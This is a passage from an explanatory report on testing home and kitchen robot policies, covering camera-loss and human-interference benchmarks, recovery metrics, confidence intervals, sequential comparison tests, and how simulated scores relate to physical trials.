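In MAIL-Bench, the robot loses part of its view while the room stays the same. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built this benchmark from 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 scenes each. They first ran each policy with all its cameras. If it succeeded, they repeated the scene and cut off a camera after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy had needed. The camera stayed off until the end.

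Only scenes that the policy could complete with all cameras count towards these results. π0.5 had completed 362 of the 900 scenes and GR00T N1.5 had completed 405. On the five tasks that involve picking something up and putting it elsewhere, they still succeeded in these percentages of scenes, averaged over the tasks:

| Lost view | GR00T N1.5, lost at 30% / 45% / 60% | π0.5, lost at 30% / 45% / 60% |
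|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera | 16.3 / 27.6 / 34.1 | 5.9 / 9.8 / 20.0 |
| Both cameras on the robot's base | 16.5 / 22.4 / 42.4 | 23.9 / 24.5 / 37.5 |
| All cameras | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 8.9 |

The policies did better when they lost a camera later in the task, which fits the head start found in CALVIN-MAX. For π0.5, losing only the wrist camera was worse than losing both other cameras, probably because the wrist camera has the closest view of the object and gripper.

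Training with missing camera views can help. Jiang and colleagues retrained both policies on demonstrations with some views removed and added software that temporarily predicts the missing images. When GR00T N1.5 lost both base cameras 30% of the way through, it retained 62.2% of its successes on these tasks, up from 16.5%. But π0.5 didn't improve when it lost the wrist camera at the same point, retaining 2.7% of its successes compared with 5.9% before.

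MAIL-Bench makes the first step of recovery unusually easy. When a camera fails, the benchmark marks it as missing, discards the policy's remaining planned movements and has it compute new ones at once. A real camera might instead freeze on its last image, which the robot could mistake for a room where nothing is moving. The benchmark's software can simulate this failure, but the official score doesn't include it.

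The score also gives credit for finishing the job without cameras. This tests how much a policy has planned in advance, but a robot in a home with a toddler should stop when it can no longer see.

### Sharing a kitchen with a person

Most of these tests have nobody in the robot's way. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, added a simulated person to 42 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365. Their benchmark, RoboHD, has four versions of each task, for 168 scenes in total:

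- The person blocks the robot's route, for example while mopping.
- The person moves an object or container that the robot needs.
- The person changes part of the kitchen, such as by closing the fridge that the robot has just opened.
- The person works nearby, perhaps chopping or peeling, without changing anything the robot needs.

The person reacts to the robot's progress, for instance by walking over once it has grasped an object. The robot succeeds only if it completes the task without touching the person.

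Under this rule, waiting or backing away may be the only way for a robot to succeed in RoboHD. In a test that checks only the final position of the plate, a robot that reaches past someone's arm can get full marks, and waiting only loses time. Too much caution also fails in RoboHD, because a robot that freezes whenever a person is in the room will never finish while someone chops vegetables a metre away.

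The success rate of the strongest policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, fell from 61.9% of the scenes without the person to 20.8% with the person there, and the robot touched the person in roughly half of the trials. The success rates of the other three policies also fell by more than half.

Chen and colleagues then put the policy under the control of an AI agent, a language model that can also process images and command the robot. Such an agent normally can't make another decision until an action has finished, so they had it write a small program, which they call a tripwire, to monitor the scene during the action. For example, the tripwire might stop the robot if a person comes within 30 centimetres, and the agent would then decide whether to wait, back away or continue.

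| | Policy alone | Agent between actions | Agent with tripwires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the person | 61.9% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Success with the person and no contact | 20.8% | 31.0% | 38.7% |

In scenes that the robot could solve without the person, tripwires raised the share of trials without contact from 61.3% to 81.3%. The gain in success is less certain, since it amounts to 13 more scenes out of 168. When the agent had to keep its first tripwire, the share without contact fell back to 61.3%, so the agent needed to update its rule for stopping as the situation changed.

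Speed is one reason to use tripwire checks. On a real robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for a decision by the agent. Someone walking at one metre per second would cover 24 centimetres during the check and over four metres during the decision. In the simulation, however, the world paused while the agent made a decision, so these delays did no harm.

The trials on a real robot ran without pauses. The robot had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person blocked its arm or moved the target. It succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires, 5 of 40 with the agent used between actions and 1 of 40 with the policy alone. The advantage with tripwires is too large to be luck, but the developers were testing their own system on only two tasks.

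Contact in nearly one in five of the solvable scenes would still be alarming in a home. RoboHD doesn't measure how serious the contact is, because it counts a light brush the same as a blow. The simulated person also has no solid body, so the robot can't push them over or be pushed by them.

### How to score a recovery

The success rate after an interruption depends partly on how good the robot was to begin with. Matched runs allow a fairer measure:

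share of successes lost = runs that succeed only without the change / all runs that succeed without the change

In LIBERO-MAX, MolmoAct2 completed 6,427 of the 8,000 unchanged runs but failed 1,336 of these (20.8%) after the change. It also completed 264 runs that it had failed without the change, so its average success rate fell by 13.4 points. SmolVLA had few successes to begin with, so its average fell by only 11.0 points, the smallest drop of any model, even though it lost 56.1% of those successes.

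The choice of which trials to count can also change the result. If the robot never picks up a block, the block can't slip from the gripper, but leaving out such trials removes some of the robot's worst failures. Yi and colleagues therefore kept every scheduled trial in LIBERO-Disturb, their benchmark of nine disturbances, which include moving, tipping or dropping an object, displacing the arm, and shifting the destination. The robot ran programs written in advance for 30 tasks. The original programs completed 470 of 801 trials (58.7%). With added routines for grasping again and adjusting to new positions, they completed 622 (77.7%). When an AI model could also write new code at the end, they completed 656 (81.9%).

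But counting every trial means including some in which the robot had nothing to recover from. The disturbance took place in about 630 of the 801 trials, and the records confirm a physical effect in only 105, because the other trials weren't checked for one. One disturbance bumped a random object, and all versions of the system completed all 90 of those trials. In a small test with π0.5, successes fell from 39 to 36 out of 40 when the destination was supposed to move, but it actually moved in only 22 trials. Testers should therefore report how many interruptions they planned, how many took place and how many had an effect.

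Recovery also takes time. In LIBERO-Disturb, the average trial lasted 4.65 seconds with the original programs, 5.47 with the added routines and 19.59 with the AI model. The AI model was also allowed more movements, so part of its higher success rate may come from that. A fair comparison of speed uses matched trials that both systems completed. If each system's successful trials are all counted, a system that recovers in difficult trials will look slow because those trials take longer. The acceptable delay depends on the job, since an extra minute matters much more when a tap is running than when a toy is under the sofa.

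A recovery system can also make a robot fail a task it would otherwise have completed. The added routines succeeded in 159 of the 331 trials that the original programs had failed, but failed in 7 of the 470 that those programs had completed. The harm was greater for small disturbances. The routines raised the number of successes from 49 to 77 out of 90 when the destination moved by 12 centimetres, but lowered it from 79 to 67 when the destination moved by only 6. Yi and colleagues leave the 6-centimetre trials out of their main result, and including them reduces the gain from 19.0 to 15.7 percentage points.

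For the toy robot, a tester who records milestones should also count the toys that were in the basket before the interruption but are missing at the end, excluding any that someone took out on purpose.

Under these measures, a robot gets no credit for stopping when it should. Measuring that requires some trials in which the robot should stop, such as when someone reaches into the basket, and others in which it should carry on, such as when someone walks past at a distance. As with hidden and missing objects, testers should report the two error rates separately, one for failing to stop and one for stopping needlessly. They should also report how long the robot took to stop and whether it resumed once the way was clear.

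### Are staged interruptions too artificial?

Pakdamansavoji moved a block at the exact moment the gripper came within 6 centimetres of it. Nobody at home would do that, but the precision made it possible to separate the effect of a changed scene from the effect of timing. If developers only waited for natural interruptions, one robot might be interrupted by a careful adult and another by an excited dog, and nobody could tell which robot was better. Some important events, such as a camera failing during a grasp, might not happen for months.

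Staged tests leave out a lot of what can happen in a home. LIBERO-MAX and CALVIN-MAX make one planned change per run, usually close to where the robot is working. In a home, a child may take the rabbit while the robot is facing the other way, and someone else may move the basket before the robot detects that the rabbit is gone. People may also respond to the robot by holding out a toy, teasing it or tidying up the last few things themselves. The person in RoboHD follows a script. None of these tests includes an owner who pauses the robot, moves things around for an hour and then tells it to carry on.

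Many of the situations in RoboRecover began as unplanned failures. A developer could make staged tests more realistic in a similar way, by recording interruptions during trials in homes, with the residents' consent, and recreating the most common and most harmful ones.

Such a record would also show how often each kind occurs. LIBERO-MAX gives all eight changes equal weight, as if the textures in a room changed as often as someone moved a toy. π0.5 lost 13.9 points on that average. If 80% of the interruptions in a home were moved objects or containers and 20% were changes in lighting, textures or clutter, the same results would give

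0.8 × 24.2 + 0.2 × 4.2 ≈ 20.2

points. The policy would be no worse than before, but its owner would see it fail more often than the benchmark's average suggests.

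## How many trials, objects and homes does a claim need?

Luck affects every measured success rate, as GR00T's uneven results at rinsing the sink showed. How much it matters depends on the number of trials, which many papers leave out. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands with several fingers and found that the number of trials behind a success rate was reported for only 70. Testers typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, 2025).

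### The interval around a success rate

Suppose the toy robot fills the basket in 18 of 20 trials. Its long-run success rate under the same conditions probably differs from 90%. A 95% confidence interval is a range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run rate.

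Many textbooks start with this formula, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 18 successes in 20 trials, the normal-approximation (Wald) 95% interval is 77% to 103%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the interval is 100% to 100%, which would mean that 20 trials had removed all uncertainty about the success rate.

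The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible rate r that satisfies

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

so the margin depends on the rate under consideration and not on the observed one. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the probabilities of each number of successes directly. For 18 out of 20, its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

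| Result | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 87% to 93% |

Wilson intervals contain the true success rate about 95% of the time on average, but somewhat less often for certain rates. Exact intervals contain it at least 95% of the time whatever the rate, so they are usually wider. Wilson intervals are a good choice for ordinary reports, but exact intervals are better when someone will rely on that guarantee, for example if a buyer's contract requires a minimum success rate.

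Precision improves slowly in both columns. Going from 100 trials to 400 only halves the width of the interval.

### When the robot never fails

Gulf News argues that a home robot would have to complete its tasks almost perfectly, because succeeding in most trials isn't enough for daily use. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), which describes a simulator for factory work, shows how much the last few percentage points matter. If jobs are independent, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance. An owner who wants the toys put away every evening would see at least one failure in most three-week periods with the first robot, but in few with the second.

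Suppose the robot has completed n independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

If a robot succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 15% (13.9% without the approximation).

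To show 99% success in this way, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5% and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over. At 15 minutes per trial, that takes about 75 hours. If the robot fails once, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

A robot whose true success rate is 99% has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and even a robot with a true rate of 99.9% has only about a 74% chance. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of showing a 99% success rate therefore needs a robot that is considerably better than that. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a robot that may start a new run of 299 after each failure will eventually complete one.

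### Trials in the same home

These formulas assume that trials are independent, which is unlikely for trials in one home. If the robot can't reach under one sofa, it may fail there every time, and the tenth failure adds little information to the first. Likewise, 299 successes in a single living room support a claim only about that room.

Statisticians describe this dependence with a number ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. With m trials in each home, the variance of the average success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

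design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same amount of information.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials across 30 homes. If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 61%. Suppose instead that each home had 14 trials and that ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then

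1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6

and the 420 trials are worth about 117 independent ones. The interval widens to about 47% to 65%.

Only the 237, the 420 and the 30 come from Figure. The equal split of 14 trials per home is an assumption, and an uneven split would widen the interval further. The value of ρ is also an assumption. At 0.2, success rates would differ between homes with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so a robot that averages 56% might manage 34% in one home and 78% in another. Nobody can tell from the total whether this is realistic, but it makes a large difference:

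| Assumed ρ | Effective number of trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.05 | 255 | 50% to 62% |
| 0.2 | 117 | 47% to 65% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 43% to 69% |

The calculation also combines three routines. It may be hard to make the bed but easy to collect toys in a home with a high bed and an open living room, which would lower ρ for the total but not for either routine. Figure reports 56 successes in 140 trials of toy collection alone, or 40%. With about five trials per home and the same ρ, the interval is roughly 30% to 51%.

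More trials in the same 30 homes can't replace more homes. As m grows, the effective number of trials approaches but never exceeds the number of homes divided by ρ, which here is 30/0.2 = 150.

| Homes | Trials per home | Total trials | Effective trials if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 117 |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | 131 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | 191 |
| 420 | 1 | 420 | 420 |

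Spreading the original 420 trials over 60 homes would be more informative than running 3,000 trials in 30 homes. Renting and preparing 420 homes for one trial each would be far too expensive, though. Repeated trials in a home also show whether a failure there happened only once or happens every time.

Objects cause the same problem. The 94% that Physical Intelligence reports for unfamiliar objects is based on five objects. If ρ between trials with the same object were 0.2, trials with those five could never provide more information than 25 independent trials, however often the robot picked them up. For the toy routine, sampling many sets of toys is therefore better than reusing one set in every home. The tester should also vary which sets go to which homes. If a hard set appears in only one home, the tester can't tell whether the toys or the home caused the failures.

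Trials can also affect one another if nobody resets the room between them. If the robot pushes the basket behind the sofa and the next trial starts from there, one mistake may cause two failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* deliberately skips resets because factory work continues from one job to the next. Figure gave each trial its own starting arrangement, according to 腾讯科技.

### Is the new policy better than the old one?

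Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because luck affects both results. Suppose the old policy fills the basket in 60% of trials and the new one in 70%. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good policies, needs about 356 independent trials of each policy. About 82 trials of each are enough if the new policy succeeds 80% of the time, and about 32 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

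The Toyota Research Institute runs 50 physical trials per task, policy and condition, which is more than most laboratories do. With that many trials, a rise in success rate from 60% to 85% would be detected about four times in five, but a rise from 60% to 70% only about one time in five. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the policies are equally good, so the report should give an interval for the difference.

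How the tester runs the trials matters as much as their number. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the light has changed, the motors are warmer and the person scattering the toys may be less careful. Running the policies in random order prevents these differences from consistently favouring one of them. It is also better to run both policies in every home, from the same starting arrangements, so that neither gets the easier rooms. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure used the same reset conditions for every policy it compared.

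In blind scoring, the person who judges a trial doesn't know which policy was running. Someone who spent a year on the new policy may be more likely to count a toy hanging over the rim of the basket as "in". 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) uses the word "blind" for Figure's evaluation. The word can refer to the person who scores the trial, the one who sets up the room or the one who decides to stop the robot for safety, so a report should specify which of them didn't know the policy.

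### Stopping early

After 50 trials of each policy, the new one may be slightly ahead but not by enough to rule out luck. Snyder and colleagues warn that adding ten trials at a time and rechecking until the result becomes significant is p-hacking, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a false discovery. With ten evenly spaced checks, a nominal 5% risk of a false positive rises to roughly 19%.

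A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials without increasing the risk of a false discovery. Snyder and colleagues' version, STEP, works with pass or fail results. The tester first sets the acceptable risk and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the tester counts the old policy's successes, the new policy's successes and the pairs completed, then uses rules calculated in advance to decide whether to declare the new policy better, declare it worse or continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a verdict.

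Snyder and colleagues report that their method needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods, with the largest reductions in close comparisons. But their guarantee assumes that every trial starts from an independent draw of the conditions, and ten pairs of trials in one living room don't meet this assumption.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

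new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy))

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 based on the earlier pairs. The tester declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 1 divided by the accepted risk (20 for a risk of 5%). If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars.

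Suppose the new policy puts away 13 of 14 toys and the old one puts away 10. Under all-or-nothing scoring, both fail, so the pair adds no evidence either way. Under partial credit with ξ = 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 3/14 ≈ 1.107, and 30 such pairs in a row would bring it above 20. Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential pass-or-fail tests, on data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials.

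Scoring partial progress takes fewer trials, but it doesn't show how often a robot finishes the task. A policy that collects more toys on average may still collect all of them less often. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, one entry had a higher average score than another but completed tasks less often. A developer who wants to advertise complete tidying has to measure how often the robot puts away every toy.

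N-SCORE can also help with clustered trials. A tester can enter each policy's average score in a home as a single score, because that average also lies between 0 and 1. The homes then have to be independent of one another, but the trials within each home don't.

Five versions of a policy make ten pairs to compare, and the chance of at least one false result grows with each comparison. The simplest correction allows each pair a tenth of the total risk, 0.5% instead of 5%, so every comparison needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) also starts by dividing the risk, but once a pair is settled it passes that pair's share to the remaining pairs. It directs new trials to the policies that are still hard to separate. The tester can stop at any time with a partial ranking, for instance that version D beats A and B while C and E remain undecided. AnyRank can use guesses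 from a simulator to decide where to begin, and a wrong guess slows testing but doesn't raise the risk of a false ranking.

Badithela and colleagues report that their method needs up to 50% fewer physical trials than other methods with similar guarantees. These savings, like those for STEP and N-SCORE, are the best cases the methods' developers found. The three teams also share members, so results from another laboratory would be useful.

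### Sixty combinations

Suppose the tester has five sets of toys, four layouts and three interruption conditions (no interruption, a moved basket, or a toy taken back out). Together they make

5 × 4 × 3 = 60

combinations. Full coverage with 20 trials of each would take 1,200 trials, or 300 hours. Even then, 18 successes in 20 trials of one combination would leave an interval from 70% to 97%.

Running each combination once takes 60 trials and 15 hours. The tester learns almost nothing about a combination from one trial, but each toy set appears in 12 trials, each layout in 15 and each interruption condition in 20. The tester can therefore compare the average results for each set, layout or condition, and would probably detect a large effect of the moved basket.

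With random coverage, the tester draws a combination at random for each trial. The average success rate is then a fair estimate of performance across all 60 combinations, and the usual confidence intervals apply. But if the tester draws 60 times and allows repeats, about 22 combinations will on average never come up, and the robot may always fail on one of those.

With adaptive coverage, the tester uses earlier results to choose the next trial. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) used this approach to choose which policy to test on which task. A statistical model predicts the outcome of every pairing, and the tester runs the one that should provide the most information for the effort required. The model can use results from one task to improve predictions for similar tasks, partly by using their written descriptions.

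In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (July 2026), Liao, Cui and colleagues applied the idea to changed conditions on a real robot. They retrained π0 to control an arm that picked up a block, set a cup upright, or took the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position on a grid of 121 points, the height of the table and the position of the camera. The arm couldn't reach every point, which left 2,331 valid set-ups across the three tasks. They ran all of them, at about a minute each, and gave partial credit. They then treated the complete results as the truth and compared quicker methods with them.

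The adaptive method began with 30 random trials. A model then predicted the score for every untested set-up and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method next ran the trial expected to reduce uncertainty most, and repeated these steps until it reached 100 trials in total. For comparison, Liao and colleagues fitted a model to 100 randomly chosen trials.

Random testing performed well, but most adaptive versions matched or beat it, and they typically reached its best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Their results also varied less between runs, which matters because a tester normally runs an evaluation only once.

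The predictions also showed that moving the object hurt the policy most, moving the camera slightly less and changing the table height least. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on the size of each change. They moved objects about 6 inches outside the trained areas and the camera about 2.5 feet, but changed the table height by only an inch. Combined changes reduced performance by roughly the sum of the separate losses, unlike in the earlier example of new toys in a new room. Separate tests would have predicted the effect of combined changes fairly well for this arm, but this result doesn't show that they would for a robot that walks around a home.

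The method did not save any physical trials in the study, because Liao and colleagues simulated both the adaptive and the random tests by drawing from results they already had. Each set-up had one recorded result, and they assumed that the policy would behave nearly the same way if the trial were repeated. They had seen consistent behaviour in repeated trials, but a full household routine has many more points at which two runs can diverge. Moving between set-ups in their laboratory took seconds. If the most informative next trial is in a home across town, running three less informative ones in the robot's current home may take less time.

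Adaptive testing concentrates trials on conditions where the outcome is uncertain, so the raw success rate doesn't estimate the average over all conditions. The tester has to estimate that average from the model's predictions, and Snyder and colleagues object that active learning lacks firm guarantees when data are scarce. A sensible compromise is to use adaptive trials to look for weaknesses during development and balanced or random trials to support the claim.

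### A test plan for the toy routine

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a robot can collect 14 toys in family living rooms in one city. A test could run four trials in each of 60 homes, for 240 trials and 60 hours of testing, not counting travel. With ρ = 0.2, these would give about as much information as 150 independent trials. Eight trials in each of 30 homes would take the same testing time but give only as much information as 100 independent trials.

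Before the first visit, the developer writes down:

- the claim, including the city and the kind of household
- a rule for choosing homes that doesn't depend on how easy they look, and a rule for replacing one if a family cancels
- the version of the policy, which stays the same throughout
- the definition of success (all 14 toys in the basket within 14 minutes, no human intervention and no damage)
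- the five toy sets, which nobody has used in training or development
- the moment of each interruption, such as when the fifth toy lands in the basket
- the number of trials and the calculations for the final report

There are four layouts: the room as the family left it, the basket on the other side of the room, an armchair moved into the usual path, and a start in the hallway. Each home gets all four. A computer assigns the toy sets and interruption conditions so that each of the 60 combinations occurs four times, always in different homes, and then shuffles the order. One family's visit might look like this:

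| Trial | Layout | Toy set | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start in the hallway | C | None |
| 2 | Room as the family left it | A | Someone moves the basket |
| 3 | Basket on the other side | E | None |
| 4 | Armchair moved | B | Someone takes a toy back out |

One person resets the room, and another scores the recording later. If the robot never gets a fifth toy into the basket, the planned interruption doesn't happen, but the trial still counts. If the developer also wants to know whether this version works better than the last one, the number of trials doubles, because both versions have to run in every home. The order has to be random, and the scorer must not know which version is which.

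Suppose the results are as follows:

| Condition | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Basket moved | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Toy taken back out | 44 of 80 | 55% |

The report should list all 240 trials with the home, toy set, layout, interruption, outcome, time, number of toys in the basket and first missed milestone. It should also include every human intervention and every trial the developer discarded, with the reason. Because the list identifies the homes by number, anyone can use it to estimate ρ and replace the assumed value of 0.2.

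With the assumed value, the interval for uninterrupted trials is about 64% to 84%. The developer can claim that this version fills the basket about three times in four in homes like those sampled, with toys like those in the five sets and nobody interfering. A claim of 90% would be wrong because it lies outside the interval.

Taking a toy back out lowered the success rate by 20 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 34 if the trials are treated as independent, so this interruption probably harms the robot's performance. The 10-point drop for the moved basket is less certain because its interval, about −4 to 24, includes zero.

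The four trials of any one combination support almost no claim. If the robot succeeded in all four trials with toy set C, a moved armchair and a moved basket, its failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 53%. A developer who thinks that combination is important needs to test it separately. As with held-out objects, a developer who retrains the robot on failures from these trials needs new homes to test the next claim.

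## Can simulation replace some of the physical tests?

The test plan for the toy routine takes 60 hours, and one combination of toys, layout and interruption still gets only four trials. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 physical trials would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. A simulator can run many rooms at once, and nobody has to rent homes or scatter toys. It can also repeat a trial exactly, as in the matched trials of RoboCasa-Shift.

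Some interruptions are too risky to stage with people. In simulation, a toddler can reach into the basket just as the gripper comes down, and a pan can catch fire, as in HomeLoop. But testers can't directly check a simulated result when the physical test is too dangerous to run. A milder physical test, such as one with a padded dummy hand, can partly check it.

### Where a simulated home differs from a real one

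Contact is difficult to simulate. As Abuelsamen explains, a finger is either touching an object or not, and it can push but not pull, so the equations of motion change form whenever contact begins or ends. Simulators solve these equations approximately and let solid bodies overlap a little, by an amount that depends on how soft the developer has made the contacts. If the simulated fingertips sink two millimetres into a wooden block, the gripper may hold a block that would slip from a real gripper.

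Cloth and liquids add to the problem because they have no fixed shape. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the simulator for *RoboLab*, their set of simulated tabletop tasks, doesn't fully capture how hard it is to handle cloth, cables and bags. A spilled drink can soak into a rug or make the floor slippery, and a simulator that only checks whether the cup is upright misses both.

Real rooms also tend to be more cluttered than their simulated copies, and real people don't follow a script the way the simulated person in RoboHD does.

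These differences can make a simulated score too high or too low. Grasping is easier if simulated contacts tolerate more error than real ones, but a policy trained on real camera images may fail to recognise a toy that looks slightly artificial.

### RobotAgentBench: 50 layouts from one home

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated AgiBot G1, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, in a simulated copy of a room in a real home. They photographed and measured the room, and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) found or built matching 3D models. People checked the copy against the original. The team then changed the floor plan and moved the furniture to make 50 layouts.

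The benchmark includes these tests:

- In 26 explicit tasks, the instruction tells the robot what to do. To tidy the sofa area, for example, it has to put a book on the table, a wallet in the drawer and a cap on the coat rack.
- Five recovery tests begin after something has gone wrong. Four start with a missed grasp and one with a cup lying on its side.
- Six disturbance tests change the scene while the robot is working. In one, a human hand pushes the coffee machine as the robot pours beans into it.
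- Four open-ended scenarios give the robot a general request and notes about the household. The robot has to prepare dinner, get ready for guests, help someone get ready to go out, or tidy the room.

In the guest scenario, the user might say only that Alex is coming. According to the notes, Alex usually has Sprite and Oreos. The robot has to serve both, put away the belongings on the sofa and throw out any rubbish, although nobody has listed these tasks.

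Two other tests measure parts of this ability separately. In one, the robot explores the home and touches the objects that need attention. In the other, it touches the one object that suits a person's needs, such as a sugar-free cola. Neither test requires the robot to pick anything up.

Mao and colleagues ran 30 trials per task or scenario. These are the scores, out of 100, for the best overall system and its two components:

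| Test | InternVLA-A1.5 alone | Codex alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit tasks | 11.3 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| Finding what needs attention | 0.7 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Choosing the right object | 10.8 | 38.3 | 73.3 |
| Recovery | 23.2 | 22.0 | 38.6 |
| Disturbances | 44.2 | 27.1 | 50.8 |
| Open-ended scenarios | 1.0 | 8.4 | 15.4 |

InternVLA-A1.5 is a vision-language-action model. Codex is a coding agent that writes programs to move the robot, and here it runs on GPT-6 Astra. In the combined system, Codex can move the gripper close to an object with its own code and then let InternVLA-A1.5 complete the grasp.

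The scores for explicit tasks and open-ended scenarios include partial credit for progress, so a score of 42.5 doesn't mean the robot finished 42.5% of the tasks.

The drop from 42.5 to 15.4 may come partly from the length of the scenarios, since a longer job offers more chances to fail. But the scenarios also withhold the task list, and the robot touched only 37.2% of the relevant objects even when it had nothing else to do. A trial also ends if the score hasn't risen for 120 seconds, so a robot that gets stuck on one task may never reach the others. Mao and colleagues found that agents often got stuck retrying the same task. Running each scenario with and without a task list would show how much of the drop comes from having to work out what to do.

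The recovery score covers only some kinds of recovery. After a missed grasp that leaves a bottle standing, the robot can often just try again. None of the five tests requires it to notice that someone has undone a finished step.

The 50 layouts also all come from one home. They give the robot different routes and views, but the training demonstrations covered the same families of scenes and tasks. The scores therefore apply to new arrangements of familiar things and are only weak evidence of how the robot would perform in homes with other furniture or appliances.

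### What happened in the real home

Mao and colleagues then compared simulated and physical results for three systems on a subset of the tasks and one version of each scenario. They again ran 30 trials per task or scenario, both in simulation and with a real AgiBot G1. The third system, OpenWAM-Alpha, is a policy trained to predict video as well as movements. In each cell, the simulated score comes first and the physical score second:

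| Test | Codex | InternVLA-A1.5 | OpenWAM-Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five tests other than scenarios | 34.2 → 31.9 | 17.8 → 13.5 | 8.5 → 8.2 |
| Explicit tasks | 35.8 → 33.0 | 11.8 → 10.7 | 14.5 → 10.0 |
| Recovery | 24.1 → 25.0 | 20.8 → 15.0 | 5.5 → 5.3 |
| Disturbances | 26.8 → 24.0 | 42.7 → 30.0 | 9.2 → 10.5 |
| Open-ended scenarios | 8.7 → 6.0 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 |

The averages fell only slightly for Codex and OpenWAM-Alpha, which is encouraging. However, the physical trials took place in the environment that the team had copied, and the team had adjusted the simulator until replayed movements had similar results in both. A simulator should match reality best under these conditions. The trials don't show how well it would predict results in another home, or how the combined system that produced the 42.5 and 15.4 would perform in physical tests.

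The order of the three averages stayed the same. This is weak evidence on its own, because a simulator with no connection to reality would produce the right one of the six possible orders a sixth of the time. The averages were also far apart, with Codex scoring about twice as much as InternVLA-A1.5 and four times as much as OpenWAM-Alpha. The result supports using this simulator to distinguish between systems whose scores differ this much in similar tests.

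Developers more often have to choose between two similar versions of a policy, and the trials give less support for using simulation to make that choice. OpenWAM-Alpha was slightly ahead of InternVLA-A1.5 in simulation on explicit tasks and open-ended scenarios, but slightly behind in the physical trials. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain the reversals, but a developer who relied on the simulated scores would still have picked the system that did worse in the physical trials.

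### Which policy is better, and how often will it succeed?

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials but 60%, 50% and 40% of physical ones. The simulated results rank the policies correctly, but each success rate is 30 percentage points too high. A developer could use these results to choose a policy, but they would mislead a buyer who wanted to know how often the robot works.

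Applying a standard discount to simulated scores doesn't reliably predict physical scores, because different systems lose different amounts. In RobotAgentBench, Codex kept about 93% of its simulated average in the physical trials. The same discount would predict a score of 16.6 for InternVLA-A1.5, but it scored 13.5. For disturbances, a discount based on Codex's results would predict about 38 for InternVLA-A1.5, but it scored 30.0.

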